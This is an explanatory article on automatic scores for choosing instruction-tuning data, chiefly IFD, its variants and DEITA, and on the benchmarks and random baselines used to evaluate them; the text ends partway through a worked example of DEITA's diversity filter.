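# Scores for choosing instruction-tuning data: IFD, DEITA and the Vendi score

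## Why score fine-tuning examples at all?

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. Its long first stage of training, pretraining, uses a huge body of ordinary text and produces a model that continues text well but often fails to do what a user asks. Engineers therefore train it further on pairs of an instruction and a good response. This step is called instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

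A pair can be as simple as the instruction "Put this sentence into the past tense: The committee meets on Tuesday" with the response "The committee met on Tuesday." Training adjusts the model's weights slightly so that each token of the response becomes more probable after that instruction. Training on thousands of pairs across many tasks gives the model a general tendency to answer.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares LLaMA-13B, which had only been pretrained, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after fine-tuning on conversations. Both models received a multiple-choice question about central-bank bond purchases, with an instruction to output only the answer. LLaMA-13B returned a full sentence, while Vicuna-13B returned only the correct option. When then asked for three examples of the effect on daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated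 a phrase about the money supply three times, while Vicuna-13B wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

*A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes public collections of example pairs such as Alpaca, which has 52,002 pairs generated by an OpenAI model, and Dolly, which has 15,000 written by company employees. Merged collections run to a million pairs or more. These collections mix careful answers with sloppy ones and contain many near-copies, and every extra example adds to the cost of training. LIMA, a set of 1,000 hand-picked examples, provided evidence in 2023 that a small set can be enough. Choosing by hand is slow, which is why researchers use automatic scores.

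### The selection problem

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, the paper that introduced the DEITA method, put the task into a formula. There is a pool of n examples, X = {x₁, …, xₙ}, and a budget m, the number of examples one may train on. A selection strategy π picks a subset S of size m from the pool. One fine-tunes the pretrained model on S, tests it, and writes Q(S) for the result. The best strategy is the one with the highest Q:

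π* = arg max over π of Q(S), where S is the subset of size m that π picks

Nobody can solve this by training on every possible subset. The larger of the two pools in the DEITA experiments had about 300,000 examples, and the budget was 6,000. The number of different subsets of that size has more than 12,000 digits, and each would need its own training run. A score replaces those runs with a prediction that high-scoring examples will lead to a high Q.

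Scoring examples also costs money. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) priced the rented computing time for the 52,000 Alpaca examples with a 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on all of them cost about $16, while scoring them with Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) cost about $111 and running DEITA's selection cost about $34. At that scale, scoring costs more than it saves, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to a better model or if the scores are reused for many training runs.

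### Loss, perplexity and similarity

Many scores start from the response loss, the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives to a response. If the response has N tokens and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each computed from the text that precedes the token, then

loss = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

For a three-token response with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their mean, 1.39. IFD is the loss computed with the instruction in front of the response, divided by the loss computed without it.

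Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. In the example it is exp(1.39), or about 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A text that the model predicts perfectly has perplexity 1.

Embeddings let us compare examples with each other. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. It usually comes from a language model. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026), for instance, uses the numbers in the model's last layer at the last token of the example. Real embeddings have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an illustration. Suppose that "Name the capital of France" has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), "Which city is France's capital?" has (0.8, 0.2) and "Write a haiku about snow" has (0.1, 0.9).

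Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The first question about France has a similarity of 0.99 with the second and 0.22 with the haiku request. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity.

### Quality, difficulty and diversity

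The literature often conflates quality, difficulty and diversity. Quality is how correct, complete and helpful a response is as an answer to its instruction. Difficulty depends on both the example and the model, so the same example can be hard for one model and easy for another. Pandia and colleagues describe difficulty scores as rankings that use the target model's own internal signals, such as perplexity. Diversity is how much the examples in a set differ from one another.

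The committee pair above is good and easy. If its response were "Purple", the pair would be bad and hard, because any competent model gives "Purple" a tiny probability there. A set of ten thousand flawless past-tense pairs would have high quality but almost no diversity.

Bad examples can look hard, and selecting them can hurt training. When Liu and colleagues selected the 6,000 examples with the highest perplexity from their stronger pool, the trained model scored 4.06 on MT-Bench, a test on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. A random selection of the same size scored 5.84. On their weaker pool, the scores were 1.89 for high perplexity and 4.93 for random selection. The high-perplexity examples typically had very short responses. The opening tokens of a response are usually the hardest to predict, and a short response has few easier tokens to lower the average. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning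 Data?* (2026) also found that hard examples are unreliable as demonstrations inside a prompt.

Authors do not use "quality" and "complexity" consistently. Liu and colleagues treat IFD as a measure of complexity, meaning how demanding the instruction is. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, class the same score as a measure of quality. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) names difficulty and diversity as the two properties central to data quality, which leaves no separate word for a correct answer. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) write in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* that what "quality" means for instruction data is "still murky". They say a measure tracks quality if the examples it ranks highest train a better model, token for token, than the examples it ranks lowest. That is a sound way to test a score, but it makes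 "quality" another name for Q, and "usefulness in training" is a clearer label for that.

An example-level score gives each example one number, so you can sort the pool and take the top m. IFD works this way, and so do DEITA's two trained scorers, Evol Complexity for instructions and Evol Quality for responses. But an exact copy of a good example gets the same high score as the original, and near-duplicates can fill the top of the ranking.

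A set-level score, such as the Vendi score, gives one number to a whole collection and cannot rank its members. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively distinct items a set contains. It is 1 for a hundred copies of one example and 100 for a hundred examples with nothing in common. Selecting data with a set-level score means searching among candidate sets. DEITA combines scores for individual examples with a diversity check. It sorts the pool by its two trained scorers, then goes down the list and skips any candidate whose embedding is too close to that of an example already in the set.

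### The tests behind the results

Q has to come from some test, and studies of data selection use the same few. On two of them, another language model grades the answers. MT-Bench, built by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly across eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In their comparisons, GPT-4 matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. But GPT-4 can still miss errors. In the bond example, it praised Vicuna-13B's answer as accurate, although Vicuna-13B had written that central-bank purchases may raise interest rates, when they normally lower them.

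AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model, and the average preference is the win rate, so 50% means parity with the baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the judge rewards length. The same GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The paper's corrected version uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. A data-selection score that favours long responses can produce a wordier model, and an uncorrected judge may rate that model higher because of its length.

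IFEval scores answers without a judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts around 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as using no commas, staying under a word limit or mentioning a keyword a set number of times. Strict scoring checks the answer as it stands. Loose scoring also accepts an answer that passes after the program strips formatting marks or the first or last line, where models tend to put pleasantries. IFEval only measures whether an answer follows instructions about its form, so a useless answer can pass.

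Accuracy tests have a right answer for each question. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has 8,500 grade-school maths word problems.

MMLU is no longer useful for the strongest models. Several score above 90, and developers of recent ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report it, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Most selection experiments use much smaller models that score far below 90, but instruction tuning barely changes their MMLU scores. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a pool of over a million examples, its MMLU score fell from 65.3 to 63.9,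 while its strict IFEval score rose from 19.4 to 46.4. MMLU mostly measures what the model learned in pretraining, so it is little help in judging which instruction data was better.

The tests also rank selection strategies differently. Diddee and Ippolito trained models on subsets chosen by several strategies and found that AlpacaEval win rates and IFEval accuracy were weakly correlated at a small budget and close to negatively correlated at a large one.

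### Why a random sample is the minimum control

A score for choosing fine-tuning data should be tested against a random sample of the same size from the same pool. The most common comparison has been with a model trained on the whole pool. *Take the Essence and Discard the Dross* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tabulated the evaluations of thirteen selection methods, and ten of them used it. This is a weak control, because a pool full of repetition loses little when most of it is removed, whichever part stays. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B separately on random subsets of 10,000 examples, about 1% of the OpenHermes 2.5 pool. Averaged over six test measures, the models scored between 57.0 and 59.3, against 59.7 for training on everything. A score that nearly matched the full pool with 1% of the data would therefore have done about as well as random selection.

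One random sample is too few for a reliable baseline. Xia and colleagues drew five, and with Llama 3 8B the averages ranged from 51.6 to 54.0. On GSM8K alone, the five models scored 53.9, 56.1, 56.9, 59.6 and 59.7. A selection method that scored 57 on GSM8K would beat three of those samples and lose to two, so a paper with a single random sample could report a win or a loss by luck. Random baselines also vary in the DEITA paper, where models trained on 6,000 random examples from the weaker pool scored 4.93 on MT-Bench in one experiment and 4.34 in another. Differences in set-up may explain part of that gap, but it is larger than the 0.34 points by which DEITA's diversity step beat random selection in the second experiment.

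The random draw decides which examples the model trains on, and the training run adds randomness of its own, for instance in the order of the examples. The test also adds noise because it is finite. If a model passes 40% of IFEval's 541 prompts, its score has a standard error of about two percentage points from the number of prompts alone. Gains from data selection are often only a point or two, so they can fall within this noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks no longer reliably separate the top models, and it advises against reading improvements within the noise as progress.

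A study should at least train on several random samples, each drawn with its own seed (the number that starts the random generator), and report the average and spread. Pandia and colleagues do this, and also repeat every difficulty-based run three times. Necula and colleagues used one seed for all their runs and list this as a limitation. Besides three ordinary random baselines, Diddee and Ippolito built a "strict random" one, sampling only from the examples that none of the selection strategies they tested had picked. If those strategies had found the useful examples, a model trained on the remaining examples should be clearly worse.

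## What does the IFD score measure?

A model's loss on a response can be high because the text itself is unusual or because the model makes poor use of the instruction. *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) score to separate these two causes.

Let Q be the instruction, including any input text that comes with it, and let A be the response, which is N tokens long. (This Q is unrelated to the test result Q(S) in the selection formula.) The scoring model computes the response loss twice, once with the instruction in front, written loss(A given Q), and once without it, written loss(A). The score is their ratio:

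IFD = loss(A given Q) / loss(A)

Both passes include the earlier tokens of the response, so they differ only in whether the instruction is present. An IFD near 0 means the instruction makes the response almost certain. An IFD of 1 means the instruction makes no difference on average, and an IFD above 1 means it makes the response less likely.

### Three examples

The losses in the first two rows below come from the 2023 paper. The third row uses invented losses.

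| Instruction | Response | loss(A) | loss(A given Q) | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the emotion in a tweet by a frustrated person | "Frustration" | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 |
| Briefly describe the coronavirus | An 86-word paragraph on illnesses, spread and symptoms | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 |
| Put a sentence about a committee into the past tense | "Paris is the capital of France." | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.10 |

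Few texts begin with the word "Frustration", so the loss without the instruction is very high. The tweet makes the word easy to predict, so the ratio is only 0.09. The coronavirus paragraph is easy to predict with or without its instruction, so the ratio stays close to 1. In the mismatched pair, the instruction makes a sentence about a committee more likely, so the loss on the actual response rises.

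IFD selection takes the coronavirus paragraph, skips "Frustration" as too easy, and discards the mismatched pair.

### The share of surprise that the instruction leaves

The difference between the two losses has a precise meaning. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, so the sums of logarithms collapse into one:

loss(A) − loss(A given Q) = (1/N) · ln [P(A given Q) / P(A)]

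The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of instruction and response: how much information one gives about the other, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Dividing by N makes it information per token. Call this quantity I. Then

IFD = (loss(A) − I) / loss(A) = 1 − I / loss(A)

Loss(A) is the average surprise per token without the instruction, so I / loss(A) is the share of that surprise that the instruction explains. IFD is the remaining share. Li and colleagues mention the link to pointwise mutual information, and a related score, pointwise usable information, starts from a similar difference in loss.

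For "Frustration", I is 5.99 nats per token. The instruction makes each token about 400 times as likely on average and explains 91% of the surprise. For the coronavirus paragraph, I is only 0.065 nats, which makes each token about 7% more likely. The paragraph has somewhat over a hundred tokens, so the instruction reduces the total surprise by roughly 7 or 8 nats. A single word with a probability of 1 in 2,000 has a surprise of 7.6 nats, so nearly all of the reduction could come from making the opening word, "Coronavirus", predictable. After that word, the response reads like an encyclopedia entry, and the model can continue it without the instruction.

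The 2023 paper instead treats the small gap between the losses as a sign that the model follows this instruction poorly and should train on it. The gap could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the response itself reveals its topic.

### What a high score can mean

IFD measures how little the instruction helped the model predict the response, but not why. A high score is meant to indicate a hard task. In a difficult programming problem, for example, the instruction may determine the response while the model is too weak to work it out. Training on such examples could teach the model something.

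Open-ended tasks also get high scores. One of the paper's examples asks for a poem about a struggle against an unseen force. The loss on the poem is 3.970 without the instruction and 3.337 with it, a ratio of 0.84 (the paper prints 0.928, which does not match these losses). Thousands of different poems would satisfy the request, so even a very capable model could not predict the one in the dataset.

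An example's IFD rank depends strongly on the type of task. Among the 5% of Alpaca instructions with the highest IFD, the most common verb-noun pairs were "write story" (119 times), "generate story" (98) and "generate list" (66). Among the lowest 5%, they were "rewrite sentence" (155), "edit sentence" (89) and "change sentence" (37). A corrected sentence mostly repeats words from its instruction, so the model can predict it by copying. Li and colleagues conclude that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding, but their data fit equally well with the explanation that IFD ranks open-ended writing above tasks with one right answer.

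A third cause of a high score is a generic response. Advice that would suit a hundred different questions is only slightly easier to predict when the model is given the question.

Noise can also get through. The cut-off at 1 removes a pair only if the instruction makes the response less likely. Even an irrelevant instruction can make the response more likely, for instance by indicating that an answer in English prose will follow, so a mismatched pair can score 0.97 and pass the cut-off. IFD selection starts with the highest scores below 1, so it would choose this pair before almost every good example.

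### From score to training set

The 2023 pipeline has three phases:

1. **Warm-up.** The pretrained model turns each instruction into an embedding by averaging the vectors in its last layer. K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, sorts the embeddings into 100 clusters. The researchers draw 10 examples from each cluster and train the model on these 1,000 examples for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data.
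2. **Scoring.** The warmed-up model computes the IFD of every example in the pool.
3. **Selection and training.** The researchers discard examples with an IFD above 1, sort the rest, keep roughly the top 5 to 10%, and fine-tune the model on them.

Li and colleagues warm up the model first because a purely pretrained model is poor at using instructions, which distorts loss(A given Q). Skipping the warm-up produced the worst selected data, although a 10% subset chosen this way still beat the full Alpaca pool. Warming up on 100 examples helped slightly, 300 helped clearly, and more than 300 gave no further gain. Choosing the 1,000 warm-up examples at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering.

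A scoring model that has been trained too much selects worse data. When the researchers scored the pool with a model fine-tuned on all of Alpaca, training on the selected subsets only matched training on the full pool or did slightly worse. They attribute this to the gap between the scoring model and the untrained model that would learn from the data. For the later LLaMA2 models, they replaced the warm-up with a ready-made conversation prompt around each instruction.

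### The original results

The main experiments used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, and two pools: Alpaca, and a WizardLM set of 63,655 examples with more complex instructions. Li's group compared models on about 1,000 test instructions from five sources, with GPT-4 or ChatGPT as the judge. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, to offset any preference for the answer shown first. Three people also compared answers to 100 of the instructions, and their majority vote decided each comparison.

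On Alpaca, the human judges preferred the model trained on the top 5% in 49 cases and the full-data model in 26, with 25 ties. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. On WizardLM, the model trained on the 10% subset had 37 wins, 31 losses and 32 ties. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time, so the model trained on a tenth of the data matched the full-data model but did not improve on it.

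The automatic tests show the same pattern. The Alpaca subset raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 26.5% to 34.7%, while the WizardLM subset barely changed it, from 62.0% to 61.4%. IFD therefore helped more on Alpaca, the pool with the weaker data. MMLU fell on both pools, from 41.7 to 36.5 on Alpaca and from 37.8 to 33.1 on WizardLM. The selected Alpaca data also gave no advantage in maths and coding, where the researchers suspect that a 7B model needs more examples.

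The paper also reports results for control models trained on 5% of Alpaca chosen in other ways. The table shows the IFD model's wins and losses against each control in the human comparison. The last column gives each control's average score on four multiple-choice tests, on which the IFD model averaged 52.06.

| Control | IFD wins | Ties | IFD losses | Control's test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
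| Random sample | 58 | 23 | 19 | 50.61 |
| Sample spread over clusters | 61 | 21 | 18 | 49.48 |
| Lowest IFD | 87 | 8 | 5 | 50.77 |
| Highest loss given the instruction | 76 | 15 | 9 | 47.51 |

Selecting high-IFD examples works much better than selecting at random or selecting low-IFD examples. The last row shows that dividing by loss(A) matters, since selecting by the numerator alone gives much worse data. But the low-IFD model did slightly better than the random one on the multiple-choice tests, even though people strongly preferred the high-IFD model to the low-IFD one. That preference may partly reflect style, because high-IFD examples are full of stories, essays and explanations, while low-IFD examples teach one-line answers.

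Response length is a particular concern because the automatic judge's prompt included "level of details" as a criterion and the 2023 AlpacaEval did not correct for length. The paper also reports only one random sample at each size.

### Scoring with a small model

*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed for scoring by using GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, without any warm-up. Scoring Alpaca took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 minutes with LLaMA2-7B.

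The paper also changed the formula. It divides perplexities instead of losses, and since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the result is

IFD (perplexity form) = exp(loss(A given Q) − loss(A)) = exp(−I)

The perplexity ratio depends only on how much the instruction lowers the average loss per token, not on how high the loss was without it. Both forms exceed 1 for the same examples, so they discard the same ones, but they can rank the rest differently. One example in the 2023 paper asks for a famous quote from *Pride and Prejudice*, and the response is the novel's opening sentence, with losses of 0.497 without the instruction and 0.026 with it. Another asks for a report on a conversation about car maintenance, with losses of 1.667 and 0.599. The loss ratio is 0.05 for the quote and 0.36 for the report, so the report counts as harder. The perplexity ratio is 0.62 for the quote and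 0.34 for the report, so the quote counts as harder. The name IFD is used for both forms, so it is worth checking which one a paper computes.

The case for computing IFD with GPT-2 is that its rankings correlate with those of a larger model. Li and colleagues ranked the examples in three datasets by IFD with both GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, and measured Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.68 on Alpaca, 0.79 on Alpaca-GPT4 (the same instructions with responses by GPT-4) and 0.80 on WizardLM.

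Selection uses only the top of the ranking, where the two models agree less. Their top 5% shared 28% of examples on Alpaca, 24% on Alpaca-GPT4 and 42% on WizardLM. Two random 5% samples would share about 5%, so GPT-2 captures part of the signal, but most of the examples it selects differ from the other model's.

The choice of scoring model affected how well the trained models did. The paper's winning score subtracts losses from wins, divides by the number of comparisons and adds 1, so 1 means parity with training on all of Alpaca. For LLaMA2-7B trained on 5% of the pool, the score was 0.94 with random data, 1.13 with data picked by GPT-2 and 1.30 with data picked by LLaMA2-7B itself. LLaMA2-7B's picks also did better than GPT-2's at 10% and 15% of the pool. Part of what makes an example useful thus seems to be specific to the model being trained, as the original definition of IFD assumes,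 and a small scorer misses that part. In human comparisons on Alpaca, the model trained on GPT-2's selection beat the one trained on the full pool by 50 wins to 32. On Alpaca-GPT4, the result was nearly even, at 49 to 46.

*Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) also reports that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on hard examples picked by a 350-million-parameter model matched or beat one trained on the full dataset.

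### The length objection

Xia and colleagues argue that text length distorts IFD, because short texts tend to have very high perplexity. The instructions they selected from the OpenHermes pool using IFD averaged only 42 tokens, which they say matches what the DEITA researchers found.

The division protects IFD from short responses to some extent. "Frustration" has a huge loss on its own, but that loss is in the denominator, so the score comes out low. Short instructions are a different matter, and the information view shows why. By Bayes' rule, P(A given Q) / P(A) equals P(Q given A) / P(Q). A probability cannot exceed 1, so the instruction can save at most −ln P(Q) nats over the whole response, which is the total surprise of the instruction itself. It follows that

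IFD ≥ 1 − (total surprise of Q) / (total surprise of A)

Language models follow Bayes' rule only approximately, so this bound is approximate too. Suppose a ten-word instruction carries 30 nats of information and the response has 300 tokens with a loss of 2 nats each, or 600 in total. The instruction can then remove at most 5% of the response's loss, so the IFD is at least 0.95 however well the model follows instructions. A long, detailed instruction with the same response could have a much lower score. Short requests with long answers therefore get higher IFD scores, which fits the 42-token average and the many stories at the top of the Alpaca ranking.

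### Scoring only the tokens that the instruction affects

*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) examines how much each token in a response depends on the instruction. After "famous scientist" and then "Albert", for example, a model will predict "Einstein" whatever the instruction was. For each token, the paper computes Δ, the token's log-probability with the instruction minus its log-probability without it. The perplexity form of IFD is exp(−average Δ). If every token had a Δ of 0.01, the IFD would be 0.99, which ranks the example near the top although the instruction barely affects any of its tokens.

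In Alpaca-GPT4, Δ was within 0.01 of zero for about 22% of response tokens when GPT-2 scored them, and for about 28% with the larger Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper's Selective IFD (S-IFD) ranks all the response tokens in the pool by the size of Δ, keeps the top 50% or 75%, and averages over only those, so the predictable tokens in a long answer no longer pull the score towards 1.

T-SHIRT also accounts for the score's sensitivity to small changes in wording. In one example, replacing "average" with "mean" in an arithmetic question made both IFD and S-IFD drop sharply, although the task was the same. The method therefore adds small random noise to the embeddings of an example's tokens 30 times and computes S-IFD each time. It shortlists the examples with the highest average scores, taking twice as many as the budget allows, then keeps the half whose scores vary least.

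The tests used 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 and eight benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, a language model judged the answers, with a correction for length or style. The table gives the average over all eight.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 42.23 | 52.50 |
| Random 5% | 42.99 | 49.70 |
| Longest responses | 46.82 | 56.88 |
| IFD, scored by GPT-2 | 46.94 | 56.81 |
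| T-SHIRT, 50% of tokens | 47.34 | 57.60 |
| T-SHIRT, 75% of tokens | 47.71 | 57.52 |

T-SHIRT came first on both models, but it beat plain IFD by less than a point. Without the noise step, S-IFD scored 0.65 points higher than IFD on Llama and 0.30 higher on Qwen, averaged over the six benchmarks that don't use a judge. These gains are smaller than the differences between random samples in Xia's experiments. Choosing the longest responses did as well as IFD, which suggests that IFD's advantage in this pool may come largely from picking long responses.

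The large gap to random selection depends heavily on GSM8K, where the Qwen model trained on randomly selected data scored 33.1 and the one trained on IFD-selected data scored 86.5. Without GSM8K, the Qwen averages are 52.1 for random selection, 52.6 for IFD and 53.4 for T-SHIRT with 50% of tokens.

The length-controlled AlpacaEval results are less favourable to IFD than the 2023 tests. With Llama, plain IFD won 8.2% of comparisons and random data won 8.1%. With Qwen, IFD won 16.0% and random data won 16.5%. T-SHIRT did better, winning about 10% with Llama and 19% with Qwen. On the 300,000-example Magpie pool, it beat IFD by only 0.25 points on the six benchmarks that don't use a judge. T-SHIRT took about 40 minutes to process Alpaca-GPT4 on one GPU, compared with about 12 minutes for IFD and 1.9 hours for DEITA.

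### Specialised uses in 2026

IFD is now also one step in pipelines for narrow tasks, where other checks can remove some of the noise. In *Quality over Quantity*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) select training data for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They first run automatically written tests on each program in a simulator and drop those that fail, so a wrong program cannot rank highly just because it is hard to predict. They then discard pairs with an IFD of 1 or more, group the rest into 100 clusters by text and circuit structure, and select the pairs with the highest IFD in each cluster.

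The paper also tested plain IFD selection of 20 to 25% of a pool of 27,532 examples. It measured the share of design problems that a model solved on the first attempt, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model | Full pool | Random | Plain IFD | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 37.2 | 40.8 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 32.3 | 33.5 | 35.9 | 38.7 |
| SeedCoder 8B | 37.8 | 45.5 | 44.4 | 48.9 |

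Plain IFD beat random selection on two models and did worse on the third. The benchmarks are small, with 50, 56 and 156 problems, so one problem changes the score on the smallest by two percentage points. Plain IFD also selected no examples from 22 of the 100 clusters, and Shen and colleagues attribute much of their pipeline's advantage to covering all 100.

Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026) applied IFD to 17.85 million translation pairs in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*. They warmed up a 4-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 examples, dropped pairs with an IFD of 1 or more, and kept the top tenth, 1.75 million pairs. A larger model then wrote new translations that followed explicit rules, such as using formal Thai, and these became the training data.

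Chay-intr and colleagues measured IFD's contribution by replacing it with random selection and keeping the rest of the recipe. In direct comparisons with a length correction, the IFD version scored 8.24 points above an even split on plain translation. When the prompt contained explicit rules, the margin was 0.69 points, within the standard error of just over two. Separate translation-quality scores on news and Wikipedia text changed by only about 0.3 points. The plain-translation test came from the same collection as the training data, and they conclude that IFD brought the model's output closer to that collection without improving its translations in general.

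## How does DEITA score examples and build a set?

IFD uses only a language model's own losses, while DEITA (Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Alignment) starts with grades from a stronger model, ChatGPT (the 2023 version, gpt-3.5-turbo). Having ChatGPT grade a pool of 300,000 examples would have cost too much, so Liu and colleagues had it grade rewritten versions of a small sample. They then trained two smaller models to imitate its grades and ran those models over the whole pool.

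### Rewriting the seed examples

Liu's group drew 2,000 seed examples at random from Alpaca. To train a model to judge complexity, they needed instructions on the same topic that differed in difficulty. They produced these with a rewriting method that *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced for creating new training data.

Each rewriting prompt asks ChatGPT to make an instruction harder by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing general concepts with specific ones, or requiring more steps of reasoning. A rewrite should add only 10 to 20 words. After five rounds, each instruction has six versions, including the original.

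For response quality, the instruction stays the same and ChatGPT is prompted to rewrite the response five times, making it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed.

ChatGPT then receives all versions of one example in a single prompt, ranks them and grades each one. Instructions get a grade from 1 to 5, or a 6 if ChatGPT rates the question too complex for it to answer.

If each rewrite and each ranking takes one request, the two sets of grades require about 24,000 requests. Grading all 300,000 examples in the pool for both complexity and quality would require 600,000.

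### Why ChatGPT grades the versions together

Liu and colleagues compared this procedure with direct grading, in which ChatGPT rates one instruction at a time from 1 to 10. The table shows four versions of a request for a birthday wish.

| Version of the instruction | Graded alone (1–10) | Graded together (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| A birthday wish for someone who loves animals | 8 | 1 |
| A message that mentions the person's favourite kind of animal | 8 | 2 |
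| Much the same request in more ornate words | 7 | 4 |
| The ornate request, plus personal memories and details about the species | 8 | 6 |

When ChatGPT grades an instruction alone, it has nothing to compare the instruction with, and it gave nearly everything a grade close to 8. When it grades the versions together, they all share a topic, so the differences in complexity stand out. Selection depends on these differences, because if thousands of examples tie at 8, sorting by grade doesn't show which to keep.

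Grading in groups compares each version only with the other versions of the same example, so a 4 for a birthday wish need not mean the same as a 4 for a programming problem. A seed instruction that is already hard will tend to get a low grade because it is the easiest in its group. The trained scorer has to learn a common scale from 2,000 separate rankings.

In the published cases, the third birthday request is harder than the second mainly in its vocabulary, with "felines" and "avians" in place of cats and birds. One of the quality cases asks for three new lines for a poem. ChatGPT gave its highest grade, a 5, to a response with nine lines and lower grades to responses with three. In another, the response names a book about a political movement. Its grade rose from 2 to 5 as rewriting expanded it from one sentence to a paragraph, although the rewriting also dropped half of the book's title.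 These are only a few cases, but they suggest that ChatGPT's quality grades partly measure length and polish. *Safactory* (2026) also found, in a test on Alpaca, that DEITA's quality scorer favours long, well-formatted responses.

### From grades to scorers

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-1 7B on the grades to make the two scorers. Evol Complexity predicts a grade from the instruction alone, and Evol Quality predicts one from the instruction and response together. (The paper gives the 7B model as the starting point, but HKUST-NLP's *Model Card for Deita Complexity Scorer*, published by the researchers' own group with the released model, names the 13B version.)

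The released code does not simply take the grade that the scorer would write. It looks at the probabilities of the six possible grades as the next token, rescales them so that they add up to 1, and computes the average grade, weighted by those probabilities:

score = 1 · p₁ + 2 · p₂ + 3 · p₃ + 4 · p₄ + 5 · p₅ + 6 · p₆

Suppose the probabilities of grades 1 to 6 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The most likely grade is 3, but the score is the weighted average, 3.45. Another example whose most likely grade is also 3 might score 2.8. Ranking by the most likely grade would leave tens of thousands of examples tied, while the weighted average separates nearly all of them. HKUST-NLP's *Model Card for Deita Quality Scorer* gives the same calculation for responses. In the toolkit's example, a request for a word describing an interface with helpful tooltips gets the response "User-friendly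 or intuitive UI", which scores 2.02.

For a conversation with several turns, Evol Complexity scores each turn separately and adds up the results, which favours long conversations. Four easy turns that score 2 each total 8, while a single instruction can score at most 6. More than half of the strong pool comes from ShareGPT and UltraChat, two collections of conversations, so this bias can affect much of the pool.

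The sum may help DEITA for reasons unrelated to complexity. The budget is a number of examples, so a set of long conversations contains more text to train on than a random set of the same size. MT-Bench also includes a follow-up to every question, and a model trained on many conversations should handle follow-ups better. Liu and colleagues did not separate these effects from the effect of complexity.

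Researchers still use both scorers. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that compares datasets for training models after pretraining, includes them among its measures.

### Building the set

DEITA multiplies each example's complexity score by its quality score and sorts the pool by the product. Multiplication favours examples that score reasonably well on both. For example, a complexity of 5 and a quality of 2 give 10, while 3.5 on each gives 12.25.

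Repr Filter then goes down the sorted list. It embeds each example with LLaMA-1 13B and finds its nearest neighbour among the examples already selected. If the two are too similar (the threshold is 0.9), it skips the new example. It stops when the set reaches the budget.

Here is how the procedure picks three examples from a pool of five, with invented scores and similarities:

| | Instruction | Complexity | Quality | Product | Similarity to nearest selected example | Outcome |
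|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plan a week of meals for a diabetic runner on a fixed budget | 5.0 | 4.5 | 22.5 | – | Selected |
| B | Plan a week of meals for a diabetic cyclist on a fixed budget | 4.8 | 4.5 | 21.6 | 0.96 | Skipped |
| C | Prove that √2 is irrational and explain each step | 4.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.35 | Selected |
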